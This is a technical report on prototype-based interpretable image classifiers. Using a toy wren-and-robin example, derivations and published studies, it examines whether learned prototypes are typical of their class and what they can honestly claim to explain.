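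| Updates | Wren prototype | Robin prototype | Boundary | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.25 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 3.80 | 2.08 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 3.46 | 1.73 | 9 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 1.56 | 9 |

After the fourth update, no bird is close enough to the boundary to trigger another, so the prototypes stop moving. The wren prototype began as the average wren and ended up paler than every wren in the data. The classifier became more accurate, but moving the wren prototype wasn't necessary for this. All nine birds would also be classified correctly with the wren prototype left at 0.5 and the robin prototype at 3, but nothing in the update rule favours that solution.

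Nova and Estévez nevertheless call LVQ prototypes "typical vectors", in contrast to the extreme cases that support vector machines rely on. This description fits Kohonen's original algorithm better, which moves only the nearest prototype and pulls prototypes away from class borders. Zubek and Kuncheva are more cautious. They say that LVQ prototypes tend to settle where a class is densest, but that when several share a cluster, they spread out to cover it fairly evenly and so may not be its most prototypical examples. They also point out that a method free to place prototypes anywhere can produce physically impossible ones. This doesn't concern them if the only aim is to tell the classes apart, but it matters more if someone has to learn from the prototype.

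### What the predictions leave undetermined

For a simple classifier, we can calculate exactly how much the prototypes can vary without changing accuracy. The calculation below is original to this report. It starts from a formula that Saralajew and colleagues use, in which a softmax over negative squared distances gives the class probabilities.

Let class $A$ have one prototype $a$ and class $B$ one prototype $b$. The score of each class is minus the squared distance from the input to its prototype, divided by a positive constant $t$, the temperature. The difference between the two scores determines both the prediction and its probability:

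$$\frac{-\lVert x-a\rVert^2 + \lVert x-b\rVert^2}{t} \;=\; \frac{2\,x\cdot(a-b) + \lVert b\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2}{t}$$

The term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ appears in both distances and cancels. The prototypes therefore affect the output only through $a-b$ and $\lVert b\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2$.

Now add the same vector $v$ to both prototypes. Their difference stays the same, and the other quantity becomes

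$$\lVert b+v\rVert^2 - \lVert a+v\rVert^2 = \lVert b\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2 + 2\,v\cdot(b-a)$$

If $v$ is at right angles to $a-b$, the last term is zero, and every input keeps the same probabilities. Since $v$ can be any length, both prototypes could be a thousand standard deviations from the nearest training item without changing the accuracy or the cross-entropy.

With more classes, the shift must be at right angles to every difference between prototypes. For 200 bird species with one prototype each, these differences span at most 199 dimensions. A 512-dimensional latent space therefore has at least 313 dimensions in which all the prototypes can move together without changing any prediction.

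Prototypes can also end up in the wrong place along the line that joins them. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and normally distributed in one dimension, with means +1 for $A$ and −1 for $B$ and variance 1. The true log-odds of class $A$ at position $x$ are then $2x$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's log-odds match the true ones:

$$\frac{2x\,(a-b) + b^2 - a^2}{t} = 2x \quad\text{for every } x$$

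This requires $a-b=t$ and $a^2=b^2$, so $a=t/2$ and $b=-t/2$.

With $t=2$, the prototypes are at the class means. With $t=1$, they are at ±0.5, between the means. With $t=8$, they are at ±4, and only about one in 740 members of class $A$ is further out than the class's prototype. All three classifiers give every input the same class probabilities, so no test of the outputs alone could tell them apart. Each is correct for 84.1% of inputs and gives an input at +1 an 88.1% probability of belonging to $A$.

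The value $t=2$ is special because it matches the spread of the data. In general, if both classes have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the best separation between the prototypes is

$$a-b=\frac{t}{2\sigma^2}\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

The prototypes are as far apart as the class means only if $t=2\sigma^2$. Robust soft LVQ, one of the versions that Nova and Estévez review, models the data around each prototype as a normal distribution, so it divides distances by twice the assumed variance. If the assumed variance is too large, the prototypes become caricatures, like the "flying" prototypes that best predicted human typicality ratings. But this exaggeration comes from a badly chosen constant, so there is no reason to expect it to match what people find typical.

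Learning $t$ during training doesn't help, because for every positive $t$ some pair of prototypes does equally well. A trainable encoder doesn't help either, at least by itself. It could rescale the latent space until the spread matched $t$, but cross-entropy would be just as low at any other scale.

Saralajew and colleagues propose an extra penalty that pushes the data around each prototype towards a normal distribution. They say this made the prototypes both generative and discriminative in their first experiments, but they give no figures. Judging by the formula, the penalty could work because a prototype at the mean of its class also classifies well when the data have the spread that the classifier assumes.

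### What the cluster and separation costs restore

ProtoPNet's prototypes are not quite as free to move. Its similarity is a logarithm of a ratio, so $\lVert z\rVert^2$ does not cancel, and moving all prototypes far away would push every similarity towards zero. The cluster cost in its training also penalises prototypes that are far from the data. In the one-dimensional example, the average squared distance from members of a class to their own prototype is $1+(t/2-1)^2$, which equals 1 when the prototype is at the class mean and 10 when $t=8$. Giving the cluster cost enough weight therefore rules out the extreme solutions.

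The separation cost works in the opposite direction because it rewards distance from the other class. ProtoPNet multiplies the cluster cost by 0.8 and the separation cost by 0.08. With prototypes at $m$ and $-m$, the part of the two costs that depends on $m$ is

$$0.8\,(m-1)^2 - 0.08\,(m+1)^2$$

which is lowest at $m=1.22$. The two costs together therefore favour a mild caricature over the class mean, and adding the cross-entropy moves the result somewhere between 1.22 and $t/2$.

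This example has one prototype per class and one vector per input, which makes the cluster cost look stronger than it is. In ProtoPNet, the cost counts only the closest match between any patch of a training image and any prototype of its class. Suppose three of the ten robin prototypes provide the closest matches for all the robin photographs. The cluster cost then has no effect on the other seven, and only the cross-entropy and the separation cost determine their positions. ProtoPNet has no counterpart to the autoencoder design's $R_1$, which pulled every prototype towards the data.

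The loss terms also train the encoder, so training can bring a robin photograph and a prototype closer together either by moving the prototype or by changing where the encoder maps the photograph. A prototype that starts near an unusual picture can end up surrounded by ordinary robins because the encoder has learned to map them there. The prototype is then central in latent space, even though the picture is still unusual.

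### What projection guarantees

Projection moves each prototype vector onto a real patch, which rules out prototypes that are impossible or far from all the data. Chen and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which this step is guaranteed not to change a prediction.

Let $z$ be the patch of a test image that is closest to a prototype, $p$ the prototype vector before projection and $p'$ the vector afterwards. Write $d$ for the distance from $z$ to $p$ and $d'$ for the distance from $z$ to $p'$. The theorem assumes that $z$ is still the closest patch after projection, that each class has $m$ prototypes, and that each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for all others. For some number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the prototypes of the correct class must also satisfy

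$$d \le \sqrt{1-\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert p'-p\rVert \le \big(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1\big)\,d$$

In words, the prototype must match the image fairly closely, and projection must not move it far compared with its distance from the patch. The new distance $d'$ is then at most $\sqrt{1+\delta}\,d$, which limits how much similarity the prototype can lose:

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d'^2+1} + \log\frac{d'^2+\epsilon}{d^2+\epsilon} \;\le\; \log(2-\delta)+\log(1+\delta)$$

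The score of the correct class can fall by at most $m$ times this amount. A slightly stricter limit on how far the other prototypes move ensures that no wrong class can gain more than that. The prediction therefore stays the same if the correct class was ahead by at least

$$2m\,\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

With ten prototypes per class and $\delta=0.5$, the prototypes of the correct class may move by up to 22% of their distance from the patch, and the required lead is 16.2. No choice of $\delta$ reduces the required lead below 13.9. This bound is loose, because a projection that doesn't move any prototypes can't change a prediction, however small the lead. The theorem's assumption about the weights also fails at the first projection, when the weights for other classes are still −0.5. Many predictions that the theorem doesn't cover may still stay the same after projection.

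If training leaves a prototype vector very close to a patch of bare branch from a robin photograph, projection barely moves it, so the theorem's conditions are easy to meet even though the displayed prototype is a branch.

Projection can make an exaggerated vector look like a deliberately chosen odd example. In the classifier with $t=8$, the prototype for class $A$ is at 4, but only about six of 1,000 members of the class are above 3.5. Projection would probably pick one of those six, so the user would see one of the most extreme members of the class as its prototype.

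### Accuracy without visible similarity

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested whether accurate networks match things people also find similar. They trained ProtoPNet and five related networks on datasets of birds, cars, and a mix of cats, dogs and other animals. They required at least 70% accuracy on the first two datasets and 90% on the third, and all but one network met these thresholds on every dataset.

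Davoodi and colleagues then showed paid online workers the prototypes that had mattered most for each classification, next to the regions that the networks had matched them with. Each question showed two matches, and the workers picked the one whose prototype and region were conceptually closer, or answered "both" or "none". Over 1,984 comparisons, workers accepted 40.41% of ProtoPNet's matches. The best network, TesNet, reached only 42.98%.

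A match can fail this test even if the prototype is a typical robin, because the region it was matched to may be the problem. So the test doesn't measure typicality, but the result does show that a network can classify most images correctly while its latent distances often differ from the similarities people see.

*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) provides a second comparison, between versions of ProtoPNet that differ only in how they measure similarity to a prototype. The most accurate version on birds, HyperPG, stores a direction in latent space, called the anchor, and learns which angle to the anchor should give the highest similarity. Unless the learned angle is zero, the best-matching patches form a ring around the anchor, and a patch pointing exactly along the anchor matches less well, so the anchor is not the best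 example of what the prototype detects.

With a ResNet50 base network, HyperPG classified 74.3% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 71.7% for prototypes that use ordinary cosine similarity. But after looking at the closest training patches for some of the prototypes, Li, Rudolf and colleagues concluded that the less accurate cosine version had learned class-specific prototypes and HyperPG had not. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a handful of pictures. They also found that each version's accuracy stayed similar regardless of how many prototypes each class had, so accuracy gives little guidance on how many cases are needed to represent a class.

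### Choosing typical cases directly

Another approach chooses prototypes for their typicality first and classifies with them afterwards. One of the simplest methods is k-medoids, which picks $k$ members of a class to minimize the total distance from all members to their nearest pick. For the six robins and $k=1$, the pale adult at 8 and the moulting bird at 6 tie. If the wren prototype is at 0.5, either choice misclassifies both juveniles. With $k=2$, the method picks one juvenile and one adult, and all nine birds are classified correctly.

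Using density peaks as prototypes gives a similar result without fixing their number in advance. A member is a peak if the data are denser around it than around its neighbours. xDNN, an image classifier by Angelov and Soares, takes its prototypes from such peaks. If density is measured by summed similarity, the robins have two peaks with $c=1$, the darker juvenile at 3 and the middling adult at 9, and these two are enough to classify every bird correctly. With $c=0.1$, the only peak is the adult at 8, and the classifier misclassifies both juveniles. The accuracy lost by choosing typical cases therefore depends on how finely the method divides the class.

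Neither method takes other classes into account. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, proposed one that does. They draw a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each possible prototype (this $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the constant in ProtoPNet's similarity). A good set of balls covers as many members of its own class as possible and as few of other classes, and it uses few balls. The method minimises

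$$\sum_i \xi_i + \sum_i \eta_i + \lambda \sum_{j,l} \alpha_j^{(l)}$$

Here $\xi_i$ is 1 if no prototype of its own class covers training item $i$, and $\eta_i$ counts the prototypes of other classes that cover it. The variable $\alpha_j^{(l)}$ is 1 if item $j$ is a prototype for class $l$, so the last sum is the number of prototypes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Bien and Tibshirani usually set $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of training items, so that the penalty only breaks ties between solutions that are otherwise equally good.

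Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large datasets, so the method adds prototypes one at a time. Each step adds the item with the largest gain, which is the number of uncovered members of its class that its ball covers, minus the number of members of other classes that it covers, minus $\lambda$. The method stops when no remaining item has a positive gain.

With a radius of 1.5, the first robin prototype is the middling adult, whose ball covers three birds. The darker juvenile comes next. The paler juvenile would also cover two robins, but its ball includes the reddest wren. The method adds the moulting bird last. It covers only itself, but covering one more bird outweighs the penalty of $\lambda = 1/9$ for adding a prototype. With $\lambda$ above 1, the method would leave out the moulting bird.

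The same thing happened on a large scale when Bien and Tibshirani applied the method to 7,291 handwritten digits from US postcodes. The first prototype was a 1 that covered 986 of the 1,005 ones in the training data. The method needed seven prototypes for the digit 1, because people write it in much the same way, but 493 for the digit 0. After the first 458 prototypes, each of the remaining 2,914 covered only itself.

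With all 3,372 prototypes, the classifier had a test error of 2.49%, compared with 3.09% for a classifier that kept every training image. The 2.49% slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Bien and Tibshirani picked the best result from a range of radii. The error kept falling as they lowered $\lambda$ and included more of these solitary cases. So even a method designed to find representative cases was most accurate when 86% of its prototypes represented only themselves. A user who wants typical digits should look at the first few prototypes and ignore most of the rest, even though those help the classifier.

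Bien and Tibshirani also compared methods on six small datasets. The table gives the test error in per cent, with the number of prototypes in brackets. The figures for the first three methods use Euclidean distance.

| Dataset | Every training item | Set cover | k-medoids | LVQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 28.9 (512) | 24.2 (12) | 32.0 (194) | 25.0 (29) |
| Glass | 38.0 (143) | 36.6 (34) | 39.4 (12) | 35.2 (17) |
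| Heart | 21.1 (180) | 21.1 (6) | 22.2 (20) | 15.6 (12) |
| Liver | 41.7 (230) | 41.7 (16) | 46.1 (120) | 33.9 (110) |
| Vowel | 2.8 (352) | 2.8 (352) | 2.8 (198) | 24.4 (138) |
| Wine | 3.4 (119) | 11.9 (4) | 6.8 (12) | 3.4 (3) |

LVQ, which can place its prototypes anywhere, had a lower error than set cover on four datasets and than k-medoids on five. Restricting prototypes to real, representative cases therefore often reduces accuracy somewhat, though the effect varies between datasets and the test sets were small. On the wine data, the 8.5-percentage-point difference between set cover and LVQ amounts to five wines. On the diabetes data, set cover was slightly more accurate than LVQ and used fewer than half as many prototypes.

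In deep networks, the closest equivalent is a Gaussian prototype, which consists of a mean and a covariance matrix describing how the data spread around it. Its similarity to a patch is the density of that normal distribution at the patch. Li, Rudolf and colleagues describe two ways to fit such prototypes. Expectation-maximisation, a clustering procedure, alternates between assigning patches to prototypes and recomputing each mean and covariance from its patches, which keeps each mean at the weighted average of the patches assigned to it. Gradient descent instead adjusts the means and covariances along with the rest of the network. The mean may then no longer be the average of those patches, because the prototype can move away from its data in the same way as in the one-dimensional example.

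Gaussian prototypes reached 61.1% accuracy on birds, compared with 79.2% for the same base network without prototypes. The figures were 73.0% and 85.2% on cars, and 74.8% and 90.0% on flowers. These gaps can't be attributed to typicality, because Li, Rudolf and colleagues trained the networks with ProtoPNet's classification, cluster and separation losses and did not measure how typical the resulting prototypes were. ProtoPNet's own prototypes did much worse in the same comparison, reaching 36.2% on cars and 15.0% on flowers, whereas Chen and colleagues had lost at most 3.5 percentage points on birds. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from the training set-up.

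## What a prototype must show to count as an explanation

A user who sees a prototype next to a photograph can draw several conclusions from it, most of which don't depend on the prototype being typical of its class. The table lists five, using the robin classifier's bare-branch prototype as an example.

| Claim | For the branch prototype |
|---|---|
| Influence claim | The match with this prototype raised the robin score. |
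| Content claim | The picture of the branch shows what the prototype vector responds to. |
| Similarity claim | Patches that the model scores as close to the prototype also look like bare branches to people. |
| Class claim | Robins look like this. |
| Use claim | Seeing the picture helps a person predict or check the model's decisions. |

### The five claims and the robin photograph

An influence claim needs a comparison, because "raised the score" means "made the score higher than it would have been otherwise." Deleting the branch prototype from the model lowers the robin score by 4.605, more than deleting either of the other robin prototypes does. We could instead keep the model unchanged and replace the branch in the photograph with plain sky that resembles none of the prototypes. The branch prototype's best match is then the bird's belly, so its contribution falls to 1.253 and the robin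 score drops from 9.187 to 5.834.

Removing the bird instead, as in the earlier example, does not change the branch prototype's contribution. The branch prototype therefore explains why this photograph scores higher than one of a robin against the sky, but not why it scores higher than one of an empty branch. This is true whether or not the displayed case is a good example of a robin.

The content claim is harder to check. Projection ensures that the picture shows where the vector came from (if the program outlines the right region, which it may not), but the vector may respond to only a few of the picture's many properties. The branch prototype might respond to thin diagonal lines, to the colour brown or to the blurred green behind the branch. Changing one property at a time and recalculating the similarity would help show which. The picture of the adult robin needs the same test, because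 a good example of a robin also has many properties.

We need people's judgements to test the similarity claim, and we have to tell them which feature to compare. The head of the adult in the photograph has a similarity of 1.980 to the juvenile prototype. Someone might agree that the heads have the same shape but find their colours very different. Typicality doesn't matter here either, since two speckled juveniles can look alike to everyone.

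The strong version of the class claim, "Robins usually look like this", requires a typical case and a stated measure of typicality. The weak version, "Some robins look like this", requires only a real robin, so the juvenile meets it but the branch does not. The claim that the whole set of prototypes shows how robins vary may even require an atypical case.

Whether a prototype is useful depends on what the person has to predict. A prototype of a branch helps someone predict how the model will classify photographs of empty branches, and a prototype of a juvenile robin helps with photographs of young robins. Typical prototypes help with typical photographs, but people often want explanations for the unusual ones.

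So only one of these claims, that members of the class usually look like this, requires typicality.

### What published criteria ask for

Hoffmann and colleagues adopt a general definition of interpretability that requires a system to describe what it does in terms that are simple and meaningful to its user. They add that the description must be credible, meaning it matches the model's internal reasoning. For ProtoPNet, they take this to mean that the network must score two image patches as similar if and only if the patches look similar to a person.

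The similarity claim is that a patch the network scores as similar to a prototype will also look similar to a person. The converse matters too, because a user who sees a patch that closely resembles a prototype will expect a high score. Hoffmann and colleagues show that each direction can fail. They altered correctly classified bird photographs so that a prototype of a bird's head would match the bird's belly, changing pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people can't see. The match with the belly became stronger than the original match with the head, and the networks still classified all the altered photographs correctly.

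For the other direction, they trained networks on bird photographs after heavily JPEG-compressing the images of 100 of the 200 species. They then compared compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs, which look almost identical to a person. In the examples they present, the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower without compression. Accuracy also fell. The networks had apparently learned to use traces of the compression. The content claim fails here too, because the displayed prototypes were ordinary pictures of birds, and a user could not see from them that compression mattered.

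The compression result is more worrying in practice than the noise result, because invisible noise rarely occurs by accident, while photographs from different sources often differ in compression, lighting or equipment. Hoffmann and colleagues present their findings as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. In their tests, data augmentation and training on deliberately altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

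The two-way condition doesn't require a prototype to be typical of its class. The branch prototype would fully meet the condition if the network gave high similarity scores to exactly the patches people see as bare branches.

Davoodi and colleagues come closer to requiring typicality. They divide interpretability into three aspects: a person must be able to recognise and understand what a prototype shows, the prototype must look similar to the region it matches, and the resulting decision must make sense. In their example, a prototype that points to irrelevant background fails on its own, before any matching. To compare prototypes, they asked workers to imagine someone pointing at the marked patch and claiming that the image shows a bird because of this part. The branch fails this test even if it shows exactly what the prototype vector responds to. The juvenile robin would probably pass,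 because it is obviously a bird and workers were asked about a bird, not a robin.

This aspect therefore combines the content claim with a weak class claim, and a prototype can satisfy one without the other. Hiding the branch prototype would leave users with better examples of robins but would also hide the largest contribution to the score. In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues name the quality and number of prototypes as the main open concern in the field. "Quality" covers several of the five claims, so a design can improve it in one sense and worsen it in another.

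### The argument against atypical prototypes

There is a simple argument that atypical prototypes make bad explanations:

1. A prototype explains a decision by showing what the model compares the input with.
2. People read a displayed case as representative of its class.
3. Therefore, an atypical prototype misinforms the people who see it.

The model compares the input with a vector that the picture only represents, so the premise about comparison is not quite true as it stands and depends on the content claim. If that claim holds, the premise supports showing the atypical case. The model compared the photograph with the juvenile robin, so showing a typical adult instead would give the user a better idea of robins but a false account of the calculation.

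The evidence for the premise about how people read a displayed case is mostly indirect. The premise fits the everyday meaning of "prototype" and Rosch and Mervis's observation that people seem to think of the best examples when they generalise about a category. But neither shows what a user concludes from a picture of a juvenile robin. A direct test would show people typical or atypical prototypes of an unfamiliar species, then ask them to pick out the average member.

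Even if the premise is true by default, a caption can override it. A caption such as "Juvenile, about one in twenty of the training photographs" leaves little room for misunderstanding. A program can estimate how common such cases are, but a person has to supply the word "juvenile", because the model is trained only on class labels. That person has to notice that the case is unusual, which is difficult when the class is unfamiliar or the oddity is hard to see.

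Showing several examples also helps, but it can mislead users about how common each kind is. A user who sees an adult robin beside a speckled juvenile learns that robins vary, but may also conclude that half of them are speckled. ProtoPNet's explanations show how strongly each prototype matches and how much weight it has, but not how common such cases are. For the branch prototype, adding more robin prototypes would help less than labeling it "background", which would make clear that the branch is not a feature of robins without denying that it influences the classification.

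The conclusion is therefore too broad. An atypical prototype misinforms people about the class if they take it as representative and nothing in the display corrects them. A better display can solve that problem with no change to the model.

Seeing only one prototype can mislead users about the model, whether or not that prototype is typical. A user who sees only the juvenile prototype might wrongly infer that the model recognises robins by their speckles and will miss red-breasted adults, when the model also has an adult prototype. A user who sees only the typical adult would wrongly expect an empty branch to get a low robin score. Both users mistake one comparison for the whole decision, so replacing atypical prototypes with typical ones wouldn't prevent the error.

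### A clear 0 with most of its weight on the other class

The argument also makes a typical-looking prototype seem safe. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) reports an apparent counterexample from a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from all other digits. The "1" in the paper's subtitle, a question about whether a 1 can look like a 0, is the label of the class "others", not the digit.

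The researchers first trained a network with four stacked layers of prototypes. They then copied the last layer's four prototype vectors into a single-layer network similar to Li and colleagues' autoencoder design, and kept those vectors fixed while training the rest of the network. This network classified 99.83% of the test images correctly. One of its prototypes decodes to a clear 0, but 66% of that prototype's weight goes to "others".

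The paper suggests that this prototype may be a decoy, showing users a convincing 0 while leading the network to predict the opposite class. This reading is doubtful, because the twelve test images closest to the prototype are all 0s and the network classifies them all as 0.

The way the network uses its weights explains how this can happen. As in Li and colleagues' design, each weight multiplies a squared distance. To get percentages, the researchers reverse the signs of a prototype's weights and apply the softmax function to them. A share of 66% for "others" then means that the prototype's weight for 0 is larger than its weight for "others" by

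$$\ln\frac{0.66}{0.34} \approx 0.66$$

This prototype adds $0.66\,d$ to the log-odds that an image is a 0, where $d$ is the squared distance between the image and the prototype. It adds nothing for an image at its own position and pushes every other image towards 0, more strongly the farther away the image is. Adding the prototype to a network with the same other weights therefore never pushes an image towards "others". The paper's reading works only if the comparison is with an average image. An image close to the prototype gets a smaller push towards 0 than the average image does, so being close favours "others" relative to the average.

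The other prototypes can easily outweigh this effect. Suppose a second prototype also looks like a 0 and adds $-2d$ to the log-odds of 0, and a third looks like a 7 and adds $d$, where $d$ is the squared distance to the prototype in question. For a handwritten 0 at squared distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 4 from the clear 0, the second 0 and the 7, the terms sum to 0.07 − 0.20 + 4.00 = 3.87, so the network classifies it as a 0. For a handwritten 7 at squared distances of 4, 4 and 0.1, they sum to 2.64 − 8.00 + 0.10 = −5.26, so the network correctly classifies it as a 7. The two prototypes that look like 0s are so close together that an image's distances to them rise and fall together, and the odd weight of one only offsets part of the other's. Whether this happened in the actual network depends on where its four prototypes lie.

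A 66 to 34 split is also not very decisive. The paper introduces a score for how strongly a prototype's weights favour a single class, from 0 for an even split to 1 for only one class, and this split scores only 0.075. The score is hard to interpret, though, because a small difference between weights has a large effect if the distances are large.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the prototype drives predictions for "others", but it does show that users can't tell the direction of a prototype's effect from its picture. Most people who saw the clear 0 would assume that images far from it are less likely to be classified as 0s, but the weights make them more likely to be.

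A related experiment with all ten digits raises a different doubt about relying on how typical a prototype looks. The researchers again copied prototype vectors from a deep network into a single-layer one, and kept them fixed during training. The single-layer network was about as accurate as the deep one, which scored 98.05%. Accuracy was also similar when they used fixed random vectors instead, and those vectors decoded to sharply defined digits.

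This can happen because the encoder and decoder were still learning. The encoder could move the images of digits towards the random points, and the decoder could learn to turn those points into images of digits. A crisp, typical-looking digit therefore doesn't show that training found a typical case and made it a prototype.

### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) separate a prototype's appearance from its function much more drastically. They used ProtoViT, a prototype-based classifier built on a vision transformer, and gave bird classifiers prototypes from photographs of cars or of bird species outside the 200 classes. The table shows the percentage of bird photographs that each version classified correctly, averaged over five runs. For the substitute prototypes, it shows the result from the better of two methods.

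| Base network | Prototypes of the 200 species | Prototypes of other birds | Prototypes of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the best base network, using car prototypes to classify birds lowers accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. In one example, the most important match for classifying a least auklet, a small seabird, is between the bird's eye and a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

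A headlight is an atypical auklet by any measure, but the influence claim holds because the match raised the auklet's score. The content claim is less clear. The prototype may respond to something round and shiny, in which case the headlight is an odd but fairly informative picture of it. Baniecki and Biecek warn against trusting such interpretations, because people who look for a resemblance between two small patches tend to find one. The same applies to ordinary bird prototypes, where few people would question the resemblance.

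A simplified model shows why prototypes from the wrong category can work. Let the similarity between an input $z$ and prototype $p_j$ be their dot product, and let $w_j$ be the prototype's weight for some class. The score of the class is

$$\sum_j w_j\,(p_j \cdot z) = \Big(\sum_j w_j\,p_j\Big)\cdot z$$

If the prototypes span the latent space, suitable weights can make the sum in brackets equal to any vector. The final layer can then compute any linear function of $z$, whether the prototypes come from birds or cars. The similarities can locate an input in the latent space even if it resembles none of the prototypes, just as distances from several lighthouses can give a ship's position.

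ProtoViT adjusts for vector length and keeps only the best-matching patches, so the equation doesn't apply to it exactly. It also has about 2,000 prototypes, which give the final layer many inputs. Replacing all of them reduces accuracy at first, but retraining the final layer recovers much of the loss. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that researchers need to separate the effect of real resemblance from the effect of the final weights.

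Restricting the final layer's weights makes them easier to interpret. If every prototype has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for all others, the final layer can't compensate for badly chosen prototypes. A high robin score then requires strong matches with robin prototypes, but those prototypes could still show branches rather than birds.

### Do people see the same similarities?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested the similarity claim by asking people to rate how similar ProtoPNet's prototypes looked to the regions of bird photographs that the model matched them to. It did the same for ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the photograph contains a certain part. Each study had 50 participants.

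For ProtoTree, the human ratings and the model's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in one study ($p = 0.49$) and −0.52 in another ($p = 0.12$). Kim and colleagues treat a negative correlation as agreement for ProtoPNet, but neither value was statistically significant, so they conclude that the model's similarity scores differ from people's judgements of similarity.

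The ProtoPNet figures are too imprecise to support that conclusion. Both p-values match those for correlations across only ten data points, where even a correlation of 0.6 would not be significant. If negative values do mean agreement, −0.52 is compatible with anything from no relationship to quite a strong one. The ProtoTree result is more informative, although it comes from a single model.

Davoodi and colleagues also criticise these studies because people interpret fine-grained rating scales differently, and because the rectangles that mark ProtoPNet's patches can include much more than the region that matched. Their own later study avoided both problems by outlining the matching regions more closely and not using rating scales. Workers in that study accepted only about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches, which is better evidence that the similarity claim often fails. None of these studies tested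 whether the claim fails more often for atypical prototypes.

Kim and colleagues also tested the use claim. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the right one. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. Participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

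The explanations therefore helped somewhat, at least when participants had to choose between four predictions. In that task, Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet only on photographs it had classified correctly. The explanations were less useful for catching errors, which is what many users want them for. Participants saw up to ten matches per prediction, so the results measure the value of the whole explanation and don't show whether typical prototypes contributed more than atypical ones.

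### How many comparisons guarantee a decision

Showing what the model compared the input with doesn't explain a decision if the same comparisons could have led to a different one. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about how similar the image is to certain prototypes, and the model must assign the same class to every image for which those facts hold.

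Their example has two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. The names in the table are only for the reader, since the network has no names for its prototypes.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
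| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network outputs "royal penguin". An explanation that shows only the strongest match would present the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8. But the beak is also the strongest match for the second image, with the same similarity, and the network classifies that image as an emperor by 137 to 115.

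Soria and colleagues find a sufficient set by adding prototypes from most to least similar. After each addition they check the worst case, in which every prototype outside the set has whatever similarity would hurt the predicted class most. That similarity can be anything from zero to the lowest similarity in the set, because the set already includes all stronger matches.

With only the royal's beak in the set, the other similarities could be anywhere between 0 and 8. In the worst case, emperor gets 216 and royal 120. The next strongest match is the emperor's neck patch, at 3. Once we add it, the remaining similarities can't exceed 3, so the worst case is 81 for emperor and 95 for royal. These two prototypes therefore guarantee the output "royal penguin", although one of them belongs to the other class. We need the neck patch because its fairly low similarity rules out strong matches with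 the remaining prototypes.

The same procedure works for the robin photograph if we treat wren as the only other class and give each prototype a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other. The branch has the highest similarity, so it comes first. In the worst case, the wren's head matches just as strongly and the other robin prototypes don't match at all. Both classes then score 2.303. Soria and colleagues count a tie as sufficient, so by their standard the picture of a bare branch is a complete explanation of the output "robin". A prototype can therefore be sufficient without being typical of its class. Adding the adult avoids the tie and gives robin a worst-case lead of 6.233 to −0.675.

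Real networks need far larger sets. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets with ten prototypes per class. Guaranteeing a classification took an average of 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars, 77.7 for cats and dogs, and 239.3 for birds. On every dataset except the digits, the ten strongest matches were usually not enough. Incorrect classifications needed larger sets than correct ones (for birds, 352.0 prototypes compared with 217.0), so a large set might be a warning sign.

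They also tried to shrink the sets by using the geometry of the latent space. If a patch is very close to one prototype, it can't also be close to another prototype that is far from the first. The triangle inequality makes this precise:

$$\big|\,d(z,p_j) - d(p_j,p_i)\,\big| \;\le\; d(z,p_i) \;\le\; d(z,p_j) + d(p_j,p_i)$$

Knowing the distance from patch $z$ to prototype $p_j$ limits the patch's distance to every other prototype $p_i$. This approach has to list pairs of patches and prototypes, so its counts are hard to compare with those of other approaches. It needed an average of 670.9 pairs for correctly classified birds and all 98,000 for incorrectly classified ones.

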